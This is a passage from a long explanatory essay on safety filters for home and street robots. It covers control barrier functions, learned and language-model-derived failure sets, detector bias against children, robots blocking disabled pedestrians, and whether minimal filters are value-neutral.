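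The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a reachability grid. For two simulated aircraft with six state variables, the team trained a neural network and turned the conditions into penalties. One version learned from an existing controller and the other from people playing a browser game. Both steered the aircraft away from each other for every starting position tested, but the team reports fully checking the proof's requirements only for the two-variable problem.

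The demonstrators' habits determine how much of the permitted space the robot can use. If someone demonstrating the rolling robot always stops it 0.8 m from people, the learned safe set will end near 0.8 m, even though the rule allows 0.5 m. Slightly closer states count as unsafe only because nobody demonstrated them. A careless demonstrator can't make the robot treat distances under 0.5 m as safe, because the hand-written failure set still applies.

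Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the proof to imperfect models and sensors, assuming the errors have known limits. They test the method with camera images in a driving simulator. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines barrier functions with constraint inference, so the experts' behavior also helps determine what counts as failure.

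### Telling the robot where not to go

A resident may find it easier to say what the robot should avoid. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts spoken instructions such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which matches words to parts of an image, draws a box around the tape in the robot's camera view. The software uses a depth camera to project the box onto the floor plan and adds the resulting zone to the failure set. It then updates the reachability filter, starting from the previous value function because most of it will still be correct.

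In simulation, the robot had to avoid a workout area in one home and a rug in another. Only the robot with the language-informed filter avoided both the ordinary obstacles and the zones people had described. A planner that received the same zones but had no filter collided with something in the first home and drove over the rug in the second. In a test on a real robot, the robot with the filter followed the caution-tape rule and reached the goal in 26.2 seconds. With a planner that had no information about the tape, it went through the area and took 17.6 seconds.

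The reachability guarantee still applies to the failure set the filter receives, but that set may not match what the person meant. The detected zone had 83% of the true zone's area when the instruction mentioned the "floormat and weights", but it was four times too large and covered most of the room when the instruction mentioned the "exercise station".

The guarantee also doesn't apply until the update is finished. In one simulated test, the update took 3 seconds, long enough for a robot at its top speed of 1 m/s to travel 3 m. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

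### Common sense from a language model

People won't think of every hazard in advance, and few would want to list them. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to list them. Their software first builds a labelled three-dimensional map from camera images. For each object on the map, it asks GPT-4o whether the item in the robot's hand would be unsafe above, below or around that object, or in one of nine other positions. It also asks whether the robot should be especially careful near the object and whether the robot may tilt the item.

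The software turns the model's answers into CBFs. If water must not pass above the laptop, the software fits rounded boxes to the laptop and extends them upwards beyond the robot's reach. The barrier function is zero on the surface of this shape and positive outside it. Where an answer calls for caution, the filter lowers the permitted rate of approach. In one demonstration, the limit fell from $h^2$ to $h^2/4$.

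An operator steered a real arm through 40 trajectories with each kind of filter. When the arm carried water near a stack of books, the operator's commands broke at least one constraint 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a filter that prevented only collisions. With the semantic filter, none of the 40 trajectories broke a constraint.

This is good evidence that the CBFs enforced GPT-4o's constraints, but not that the constraints were right, because the team counted violations against those same constraints. In a separate test with more than 50 constraints chosen by the team, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. At those rates, for every 100 real constraints, it would miss one and add about 66 unnecessary ones, so most of its errors would make the robot overcautious. The test can't reveal hazards that neither the model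 nor the team thought of.

Brunke and colleagues made the limit on tilting the cup a penalty rather than a hard constraint, because a hard constraint could leave the filter without any acceptable command. The filter can therefore still tilt a full cup if the other constraints leave few alternatives.

A language model can also judge actions directly against written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) generate a constitution of such rules from data that include images and hospital injury reports, then automatically amend it to add exceptions and detail. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with 84.3% of the answers in ASIMOV, the team's benchmark of undesirable situations, which was better than with human-written constitutions. This approach can cover rules that have no geometric form,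 but it gives up the control-theoretic guarantee that an acceptable action will always be available later.

### Learning what a spill looks like

Nakamura and colleagues learn both the failure set and the dynamics from camera images. They begin with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z$, and predicts how a command will change that state. For the bag of sweets (Skittles), they trained it on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 the robot moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling any sweets, and in 150 it spilled some.

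People then marked the images that showed a failure, and a second network learned a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for such images. A *latent safety filter* applies the reachability recursion to these learned quantities:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\,\ell(z),\ \max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after command $u$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its predictions if it makes more than one. In a simulated task where the robot had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours, $V$ became negative as the neighbours began to tip, well before they fell.

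On the real arm, the team tested the filter with a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. Alone, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and three of those spills involved a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a second policy that already lifted the bag well. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it didn't prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar but couldn't predict how they would move.

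They acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can each be wrong. Even a perfect solution would only make the robot avoid what its world model represents as failure. The formula also omits the worst-case disturbance that makes ordinary reachability analysis robust.

The people who label the images decide what counts as a failure. If they ignored single spilled sweets, the filter would allow small spills. The method also needs recordings of failures. Spilling sweets to make these recordings is harmless, but nobody can collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring someone.

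*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the last-moment override with a smoother correction. The earlier type of filter prevented some spills but often left the arm stuck. From two of the starting positions, the new filter reduced spills and let the robot finish the job more often.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds a disturbance back into the calculation by letting it alter the world model's predictions, and tests the result on simulated manipulation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. The filter considers a wider range of states when recent errors are larger, and uses the lowest safety value in that range. This makes the robot more cautious after a large prediction error, but that error may already have led to an accident.

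### What the world model leaves out

Caution doesn't help if the latent state omits the hazard. A world model learns to predict its own next latent state, and it can do this well even if that state leaves out an obstacle. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, every filter that uses this state has to treat them alike.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. The ball's motion sensors couldn't detect a block placed at random in the maze, but the camera could. The team compared three ways of using examples labelled safe or unsafe, and set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

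| Where the safety labels are used | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a classifier added to a finished world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| In training the world model itself | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| In a separate image encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The team also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter gave the same output for both scenes in every pair. The separate encoder, which was trained only to predict safety, distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, but it hit a wall or the block in 48% of all episodes, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

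The 2% limit comes from *conformal calibration*, which gives a learned filter a probabilistic guarantee. The team took 598 unsafe actions that the network hadn't trained on, ranked them by the network's danger score, and set the threshold at the eleventh lowest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or about 1.8%.

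This guarantee is an average over all unsafe actions. The first filter met it while accepting 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, since most of the danger came from the walls. Similarly, a filter used near people could meet an overall limit but often fail to protect wheelchair users if few recordings included them. The calibration also used random actions, and the guarantee does not yet cover actions chosen by a planner. These results come from a single simulated environment, but the underlying problem affects any filter that relies on a compressed image.

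### Choosing how cautiously to approach the edge

People can also influence a filter without changing what counts as failure. For example, someone could watch the rolling robot approach once with $\gamma = 1$ and once with $\gamma = 4$, which have the same safe set, and say which approach they prefer. A computer can use a series of these comparisons to find a setting that suits that person.

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) uses such comparisons to choose a controller's parameters. The method starts with a provably safe but overcautious controller and relaxes its robust safety requirements. *POLAR* (2022) describes using the same approach on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot and says it preserves the safety guarantees.

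That depends on which parameters people adjust. Changing $\gamma$ leaves the guarantee intact if the filter runs fast enough, but other parameters allow for errors in the model or sensors, and reducing them can break the guarantee. In the earlier example of inaccurate motors, the error allowance that keeps the robot outside the half-metre limit also slows its approach, so an observer in a hurry may prefer a smaller one. The observer may never notice the lost safety margin, because a few short trials rarely reveal it. To keep the guarantee, a designer should let people choose only among settings that already satisfy it.

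The choice also depends on who is watching. An operator across the room may prefer a brisk approach that would alarm the person in the robot's path.

### When residents disagree

Santos and colleagues define the correct failure set as the one "in the human's mind", which assumes there is only one human. Their software adds each new zone to the existing set and has no step for removing zones.

When every instruction adds to the failure set, residents can forbid routes but not permit them. Suppose Ana tells the robot not to drive over the rug, which covers the whole doorway to the bedroom. Ben, who shares the flat, is in bed and needs the robot to bring his medicine. Ana's instruction prevents the robot from reaching him, and he can't cancel it by asking the robot to come in. He can only add restrictions, such as forbidding the kitchen because the noise wakes him.

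Other rules for combining instructions also have problems. If the robot avoids only places that both residents forbid, either resident can overrule the other's wish to be left alone. If it follows the latest instruction, the outcome depends on who spoke last. Giving the owner the final say is simple, but the owner may be a landlord, an employer or a relative who lives elsewhere.

A rule about property can also weaken the protection of people. Suppose the filter must keep the robot off the rug and at least 0.5 m from everyone, with both margins measured in metres. The robot is standing between Ben and the rug when Ben walks towards the rug and stops 0.3 m from its edge. The robot can't satisfy both limits. A fallback that makes the worst margin as large as possible would leave the robot 0.1 m onto the rug and 0.4 m from Ben, because it gives equal weight to breaking each limit by 0.1 m.

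Designers can prevent this by ranking limits that protect people's bodies above those that protect property. They could also record who asked for each limit and let that person withdraw it. An instruction such as "don't touch me" should take effect at once and apply only to the person who gave it. An instruction about a shared room affects everyone who uses the room, so the robot could follow it provisionally and ask the other residents before making it permanent. These measures still leave out visitors, who may not know that the robot accepts instructions or which ones others have already given it.

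## Harms that a safe set can leave out

Even if residents agree on every limit they give a robot, it can harm them in ways that none of those limits describe. The harm may depend on a fact that no sensor measures, occur long after the robot has left, or affect someone the sensors missed.

### Two ways to classify hazards

Two papers from 2026 classify the hazards of robots that run on large pretrained networks. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested gatekeeper) sort them by what a robot has to get right: staying within physical limits (*action safety*), choosing something that suits the situation (*decision safety*), and behaving in ways that people find predictable, understandable and trustworthy (*human-centred safety*). Sinha and colleagues sort them by where they come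 from: the situation (*contextual hazards*), behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant well (*misalignment*), and those who misuse or attack the robot (*adversarial actors*).

| Example | Kim and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's arm hits someone | Action safety | Contextual hazard (physical) |
| The robot serves peanuts to someone allergic | Decision safety | Contextual hazard (semantic) |
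| People can't tell what the robot will do next | Human-centred safety | Misalignment |
| A hacker edits a warning sign out of the camera image | A cause of unsafe decisions and actions | Adversarial actors |

The first scheme is more useful for dividing up the engineering work, because a conventional safety filter covers action safety and little else. The second is better for finding what a designer has forgotten, because it also covers people who might want the robot to fail. Neither has a separate category for harm that a robot causes by doing nothing, or for harm that falls mainly on certain groups of people.

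Sárosi's review showed that most research on humanoid safety concerns the first row of the table. Cybersecurity is among the topics that get less attention. This priority is defensible for machines heavy enough to crush someone, but it leaves designers with less research on the other hazards.

### Facts that the state leaves out

A collision filter's state contains positions and speeds. When a robot carries a plate of satay to the table, those variables are the same whether or not the person sitting there is allergic to peanuts, so the filter has to treat both cases alike.

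The missing fact is easy to add to the model. Let $a$ be 1 if the person is allergic to peanuts and 0 if not, and let $p$ be 1 if the food contains peanuts and 0 if not. The failure set then includes every state in which the plate is within the person's reach and $ap = 1$. But the robot's sensors can't detect an allergy, so someone has to enter it, and the guarantee depends on that entry being correct. A cautious designer could set $a = 1$ for anyone whose allergies are not on record. For peanuts alone, this would rule out few foods. If the designer did the same for milk, eggs, wheat, soya and fish, the robot could serve those people very little.

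The number of such facts is also a problem. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but some are dangerous, such as bleach and ammonia, which a robot told to "clean the kitchen" should never mix. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all these rules, and the methods that learn them from language models or images make mistakes.

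A robot can also invade someone's privacy without moving. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. A filter could keep the camera away from places where it can see into an occupied bathroom, but it can't control who watches a recording later. Better collision protection can make privacy worse, because it needs sensors that track people closely. As one remedy, Sinha and colleagues suggest sensors that capture less. A laser scanner, for instance, can measure the distance to a person without taking a recognisable picture.

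Gestures are even harder to define as safe or unsafe. The same position of a robot's fingers may be friendly in one country, rude in another, and just the start of a grasp when a cup is in front of the hand. A list of banned hand shapes would block some useful movements and miss many insulting gestures.

Kim and colleagues propose handling these harms with a *decision gate* rather than a motion filter. The decision gate checks a plan before the robot starts and can reject it or ask the user a question. It is followed by an *action gate*, which is an ordinary safety filter. The division makes sense because the robot needs to check a guest's allergies once per meal but its distance from the guest many times a second.

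The decision gate may rely on a language model much like the one that made the plan, so the two may make the same errors. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous meal once in 1,000 times. A gate that catches 90% of these errors reduces the rate to one in 10,000. If the gate misses half of them because the two models learned from similar data, the rate falls only to one in 2,000. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They support their design with worked examples and have not yet tested it in experiments.

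### Harms that arrive late

Suppose a robot tidying a bedroom leaves a blanket on a space heater, and the blanket could catch fire after ten minutes. A filter with a ten-second horizon wouldn't detect the danger, and a longer horizon wouldn't help by itself. The maximal safe set covers all future time, but only for the variables in the model, and a model of positions and speeds doesn't include temperature.

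Even with a perfect model of the fire, a least-restrictive filter would let the robot leave the blanket on the heater until the last moment at which it could still prevent the fire. If the robot needs two minutes to come back and remove the blanket, it could spend the first eight minutes vacuuming the hall. If someone switched it off after five minutes, the blanket would stay on the heater. Every filter assumes that its fallback remains available, but a robot is much more likely to lose a fallback that it may need in eight minutes than one that only requires braking for 0.75 s.

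A flat rule against putting blankets on heaters is more cautious than necessary, since a blanket does no harm there for a few seconds. But the rule is far more reliable and needs no model of fire. This is a good reason to catch delayed harms in the plan and leave the next few seconds to the filter. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether physical and semantic safety will need separate techniques or one set of methods can cover both.

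Other delayed harms depend on what a person does next. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who might swallow it whole and choke. A worst-case filter would forbid this, but it would also forbid handing scissors to an adult, who might stab someone. The designer has to judge which of these behaviours is likely enough to matter, whereas a worst-case model can only include or exclude each one.

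### Fear and surprise

People may be frightened of a robot that never comes near its failure set. Sinha and colleagues summarise research on two qualities of motion that make a robot easier to be around. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and *legible* if it lets an observer work out the goal as early as possible.

Suppose the rolling robot is going to pass a person on the left. The most direct route will look natural if the person already knows this, but if they don't, the robot should move left while it is still several metres away, even though that takes slightly longer. A filter that intervenes as little as possible does nothing to encourage the early move, and its corrections can make it harder to tell where the robot is going. For example, it might briefly turn the robot right to avoid a second person coming out from behind a pillar.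 The first person, who can't see the second, will then expect the robot to pass on the right.

Surprise can also lead to physical injury. Someone who steps back from an approaching robot may trip over a kerb. If the robot stayed at least the required half metre away, the fall doesn't count as a failure under the filter's definition.

Adding comfort to the failure set would create other problems. In a corridor 2 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide and a person who takes up 0.5 m can pass with at most 0.9 m between them. The half-metre limit allows this, but a comfort limit of 1.2 m would make the robot wait at the end of the corridor or back out. People also differ in what frightens them, and Kim and colleagues point out that people's trust and expectations change as they spend time with a robot, so a fixed limit would soon be out of date. These are good reasons to leave comfort to the task policy,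 as Hsu and colleagues do. The robot can also explain what it is about to do. Sinha and colleagues see this as a promising use for models that produce text, though they treat it as an open question whether today's large robot models can learn to move legibly.

### Harm from not acting

Most failure sets include harm a robot might do to people but leave out harm that may come to them if it does nothing. For example, a filter that forbids contact stops a care robot from catching a woman who stumbles next to it.

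A force limit hardly helps when a robot needs to catch a falling person. Holding up a 70 kg person takes about 690 newtons, and stopping her within another 20 cm after she has dropped 30 cm takes an average of about 1,700 newtons. The 150-newton limit used earlier to calculate an arm's speed would rule out both, although the robot could still slow her fall a little.

Adding falls to the failure set would be worse. If people can stumble at any moment, the safe set contains only states from which the robot can catch everyone who falls. With two people in different rooms there are no such states, so the safe set is empty and the filter can't guarantee anything.

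A designer could instead lift the force limit whenever the robot detects a fall, but false alarms would then be dangerous. Suppose a resident falls near the robot once a year and drops heavily into an armchair ten times a day. If the detector mistakes one in 1,000 of those drops for a fall, the robot will grab the resident at full strength almost four times a year. The exception is worthwhile only if catching the one real fall prevents more harm than the false alarms cause.

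Kim and colleagues describe a case that is easier to solve. A robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while holding the pan. Their system instead translates the danger of burns into a larger distance for the filter to enforce, such as 1 m instead of 0.3 m. The robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan down further away. This works because putting the pan down is both the robot's task and its safest manoeuvre.

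The same example shows why adding more checks doesn't always make a robot safer. If three independent checks each reject 10% of harmless plans, together they reject 27%, and some of those rejections will stop the robot when stopping could cause harm. Kim and colleagues therefore want the checks coordinated, so that the decision gate approves a plan if the filter can enforce the distances it requires.

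One can reply that rescuing people is not the filter's job, and that a robot that reliably avoids causing injuries is worth having even if it doesn't prevent any others. This argument is convincing for a warehouse robot but less so for a care robot that someone bought because they tend to fall.

### People whom the sensors miss

A filter usually computes a separate constraint for each person its sensors detect, so it gives less protection to people the sensors miss more often. Most of the evidence for unequal detection comes from software for self-driving cars. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that all 24 of the top methods on one benchmark missed children more often than adults, while the differences between men and women were not significant. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reported that several models were worse at detecting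 people with darker skin.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on street images with 20,115 age labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that the detectors missed children more often than adults by 19.67 percentage points, and dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people by 7.52 points. The corrected version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still found that the detectors missed a larger share of children (43.89%) than of adults (23.75%). The detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people, by an average of 0.44 points, but this difference was not significant.

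The corrected version also compares day and night:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.16% | 44.01% |

Only one of the four datasets has skin-tone labels, so the skin-tone rows can be compared with each other but not with the other rows. The gap between men and women at night is statistically significant. The figure for children at night is less certain because the main night-time dataset contained only 68 children.

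More accurate detectors missed fewer people, but they did not reduce the inequality between adults and children. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children, a rate about five times as high. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image. If so, the gap may be narrower for an indoor robot that sees people from two or three metres away.

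These rates also apply to single images. A robot that processes ten images a second has many chances to detect a child before reaching them, but whatever hides the child in one image, such as poor light, will often hide them in the next. The study tested research software, not the systems in commercial vehicles. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, told Government Technology in *Are Driverless Cars Less Effective at Spotting Kids and People of Color* that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems and so probably have the same problem. Waymo replied that its cars use other sensors as well as cameras.

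Posture also affects whether a detector finds a pedestrian. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) analysed about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities and found that detectors were worse at finding people with their legs together, which usually means standing still, and people seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of a vehicle would be. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. Even with the most accurate detector, at a medium confidence threshold, the miss rate was 9.6 points higher for people whose right knee was hidden.

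None of these studies measured how often detectors miss wheelchair users. Wheelchair users may be harder to detect because a wheelchair or blanket can hide their legs, but this is an inference. Moura (2022), in a brief for the disability-rights organisation DREDF, criticises the lack of disabled people in the data used to train and test self-driving vehicles. Detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users well if they are trained on enough suitable images.

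A robot can also detect a person correctly and still mispredict how they will move. According to *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019), nearly all research on how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact assumes an able-bodied pedestrian, so the resulting models may mispredict how someone in a wheelchair will cross a road. For example, a robot could wrongly expect a wheelchair user to step aside.

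A filter can avoid a child it doesn't recognise as a person if a laser scanner detects the child as a solid object and the filter keeps away from all solid objects. The child still gets less protection if the filter assumes that unrecognised objects stay still. The rolling robot would then start braking at 1.06 m instead of the 2.26 m it needs for someone walking at 1.6 m/s, so a child walking towards it at that speed would reach the robot before it stopped. Treating every object as a possible person would remove the difference, but the robot would then have to move very slowly past furniture too.

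### Whose path the robot blocks

When a filter prevents a collision by stopping the robot, the robot can block other people's way. On a pavement 1.5 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide that stops in the middle leaves 0.45 m on each side, which is enough for most people on foot but too narrow for a wheelchair user. If the robot stops on a dropped kerb, it may leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes how a delivery robot stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose. She waited for it to identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move. This would count as a success for a filter designed only to prevent collisions.

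A sudden stop can also cause a collision. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that in West Hollywood in September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter and then braked. He crashed into it as he sped up to get around it. Serve said a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead made the robot impede him. The robot then stopped completely because it sensed a pedestrian close by. The company considers a full stop the robot's "fail-safe state".

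Passive safety only requires the robot to be standing still at the moment of any impact, so it doesn't account for the room a scooter behind the robot needs to stop. Suppose a scooter is following the moving robot at 1.5 m/s, its rider takes a second to react, and it brakes at 1.5 m/s². When the robot brakes, it stops within 0.56 m, while the scooter travels 2.25 m before stopping. If the scooter starts less than about 1.7 m behind, it will hit the robot.

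It is unclear how common such incidents are. The manager of Santa Monica's delivery-robot programme says in a story carried by WDBO that complaints are infrequent, with 50 to 100 robots on the city's streets. That is some evidence that most encounters go smoothly, but the count leaves out people who don't know where to complain or who have started to avoid certain streets. The robots may also help some disabled people. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco Robotics, which runs about 1,000 robots, now sends data on obstacles such as fallen e-scooters to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. This helps the app's users but doesn't clear the path for people in wheelchairs.

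Engineers can include blocking in the failure set, for instance by requiring a stopped robot to leave a passage at least 0.9 m wide. On the 1.5 m pavement, the robot would have to stop right at the edge. Full braking would no longer be enough as a fallback, because the robot would also have to steer to the side and check that the space there was free. The guarantee would then depend on more sensors and a longer manoeuvre. If someone was already standing at the edge, the robot might have to either block the pavement or get too close to them.

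## Are minimal safety filters neutral between values?

A defender of safety filters can accept that robots block pavements and frighten people, and still maintain that the filter itself is *value-neutral*, meaning that it favours no position on questions of value about which the people affected disagree. On this view, a filter is like a household fuse, which cuts the current before the wires overheat, whatever appliances are running.

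### The argument for neutrality

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The filter doesn't use the task's goals.
2. It changes only commands that would lead to failure.
3. Everyone affected wants those failures avoided.
4. Which commands lead to failure is a question of fact.

A filter like that would not favor any side in disagreements about what the robot should do, and it would enforce only one value, which everybody shares.

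Engineers have defended parts of this argument. Hsu and colleagues show that a designer can build a filter without knowing the task, and they describe failures as conditions that a robot must avoid "at all costs". Kim and colleagues, who proposed the decision gate, want a robot's guardrails to share no parameters or training objectives with the model they check, so that outsiders can audit them separately. Neither paper claims that filters are neutral between people's values, and a filter that is independent of the task and the model can still favour some people over others.

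### Goals that the filter doesn't use

A filter can make some goals much harder to reach than others, even if it doesn't take the robot's goals into account. Suppose a hospital robot sweeps a 60 m corridor at night and carries medicine along it during visiting hours. At night the corridor is empty, so the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and takes 40 seconds. By day there is usually someone about a metre ahead. A filter that allows for people walking at 1.6 m/s limits the robot to about 0.54 m/s, so the delivery takes nearly two minutes. If the filter requires a half-metre gap, the robot can't guide a blind visitor by the elbow.

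The defender can reply that every general rule has uneven effects. A speed limit burdens commuters more than tourists, but nobody concludes that the legislators were biased against commuters. Political philosophers similarly distinguish between laws that can be justified without favouring a particular way of life and laws that affect every way of life equally. Hardly any law meets the second standard, so it seems unfair to hold a filter to it.

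This reply would work if designers chose the failure set without considering the robot's tasks, but they often don't. A robot that helps people dress has a force limit instead of a minimum distance because a minimum distance would make dressing impossible. Its designers judged that the help was worth the contact, and someone who would rather dress with difficulty than let a machine touch them may disagree. Goals therefore influence the filter through the choice of failure set. The proof that separating safety from the task does not reduce performance compares the filtered robot only with other robots under the same limits, so it doesn't answer this objection.

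### Whose plan is the default

Defining a "minimal" change to a command requires a measure of distance between commands, and changing the weights in that measure can make the robot swerve instead of brake. A defender of neutrality can avoid part of this problem by choosing the least-restrictive filter. Whether that filter intervenes depends only on the failure set and the model of how things move, although it still needs a rule for choosing the replacement command. But engineers can't compute the least-restrictive filter for most robots, and the more cautious filters they use instead also block some harmless commands, so premise 2 is false of nearly every filter in use.

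Designers also have to decide what to measure the change from, and they nearly always choose the task policy's command. Suppose a robot and a man on crutches are about to meet at a narrow doorway. The robot could wait three seconds, or it could continue at a permitted distance and speed and make the man step back. A filter that minimises changes to the command lets the robot continue, because it counts the robot's delay as a change but not the man's step back. An equally precise filter could instead minimise changes to what pedestrians were doing.

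Measuring a filter's intervention from the robot's command makes the operator's plan the default, and other people have to adapt to it. That is reasonable in a warehouse aisle reserved for robots, but on a pavement it implies a judgement about who should give way. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, quote Ben Green's remark that "to remain apolitical is itself a political stance", by which he means one that preserves the status quo. This applies well to minimal intervention, which preserves whatever the task policy was about to do.

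### Agreeing on harms but not on their price

Almost nobody wants a broken bone, so premise 3 is convincing for serious injuries. Hsu and colleagues give three examples of unacceptable failures: a self-driving car leaving the highway, a robotic prosthesis forcing a joint past its range of motion, and a drone falling out of the sky. But a driver might leave the road to avoid a child, and someone recovering from surgery might want a device to push a stiff joint further than it moves easily.

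Disagreement grows when the harms are milder or harder to avoid. Two people can agree that a bruise is bad and still disagree about how long they would wait to avoid a small risk of one. Premise 3 covers only their wish to avoid the bruise, but the filter also determines how long they wait. Discomfort is even harder to agree on because, as Kim and colleagues note, what feels safe is subjective and depends on context.

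People can also disagree about whom to protect when a robot can't protect everyone. With equal weights and squared penalties, the robot caught between two people in a corridor stands still and violates both margins equally. If a collision would break a bone 1% of the time for one of them, a healthy adult, and 20% of the time for the other, who has osteoporosis, equal violations mean very unequal risks of injury. A designer could minimise the expected number of fractures, which favours the person with osteoporosis, or toss a coin to give both the same chance of full protection. Each rule treats the two people equally in some respect, so choosing a rule means deciding which kind of equality matters. None of these rules is neutral between someone who wants equal margins and someone who wants the frailer person to come first.

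### How sure is sure enough?

Premise 4 conflicts with the argument from *inductive risk* in the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison needs much better evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In a more recent version quoted in *Inductive Risk*, Douglas (2009) says that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set the burden of proof accordingly.

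Filter designers accept hypotheses too. A designer who assumes a top walking speed of 1.6 m/s accepts that nobody near the robot will move faster. A higher figure is less likely to be wrong but causes more needless slowing.

A probabilistic filter makes the tradeoff explicit. Let $p$ be the probability that a command would cause a collision, $C$ the cost of a collision and $D$ the cost of a needless stop. If stopping always prevents the collision, passing the command has an expected cost of $pC$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Blocking is therefore better when

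$$p > \frac{D}{C+D}.$$

A designer who considers a collision 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop should block any command with a collision risk above about one in 1,000. A limit of one in a million per command makes sense only if a collision is about a million times as bad. Nobody can find that ratio by measuring the robot or its surroundings. The two errors also affect different people, since a collision hurts a pedestrian while a needless stop burdens the operator or a patient waiting for medicine. Even for a robot vacuum cleaner that might bump into a toddler, parents and manufacturers could easily disagree about how rare such failures must be.

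A dispute about face recognition involved a similar choice. Dobbe and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of members of Congress with public arrest photos. People of colour made up 40% of the members it falsely matched, which the ACLU considered disproportionate. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. The two sides could have agreed on the error rate at every threshold and still disagreed about whether the police should use the software. A robot's person detector also has a threshold, and lowering it makes the robot miss fewer people but stop more often for objects such as coat stands.

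One reply to Rudner is that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide. Engineers could likewise publish the collision risk for each assumed walking speed and let a regulator choose. This would be good practice, but someone must still choose a speed before the robot starts work, because the filter has to pass or block every command. Planning for the worst case doesn't avoid the choice either, because a filter that allows for sprinters gives almost no weight to delay, and people who need the robot to be quick may object.

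Dressel (2022), in *Inductive Risk: Does It Really Refute Value-Freedom?*, distinguishes the claim that scientists should keep such value judgements out of their work from the claim that they can. The distinction helps here because engineers have to choose a threshold or a bound to build a filter, but they don't have to choose it according to their own values. A defender can also fall back on a conditional version of premise 4. Once somebody has fixed the failure set, the bounds on human motion and the acceptable risk, it is a question of fact which commands break the rules. This is true, and engineers need it to prove anything about a filter, but people can still disagree about the failure set, the bounds and the acceptable risk.

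### Where "safe" begins

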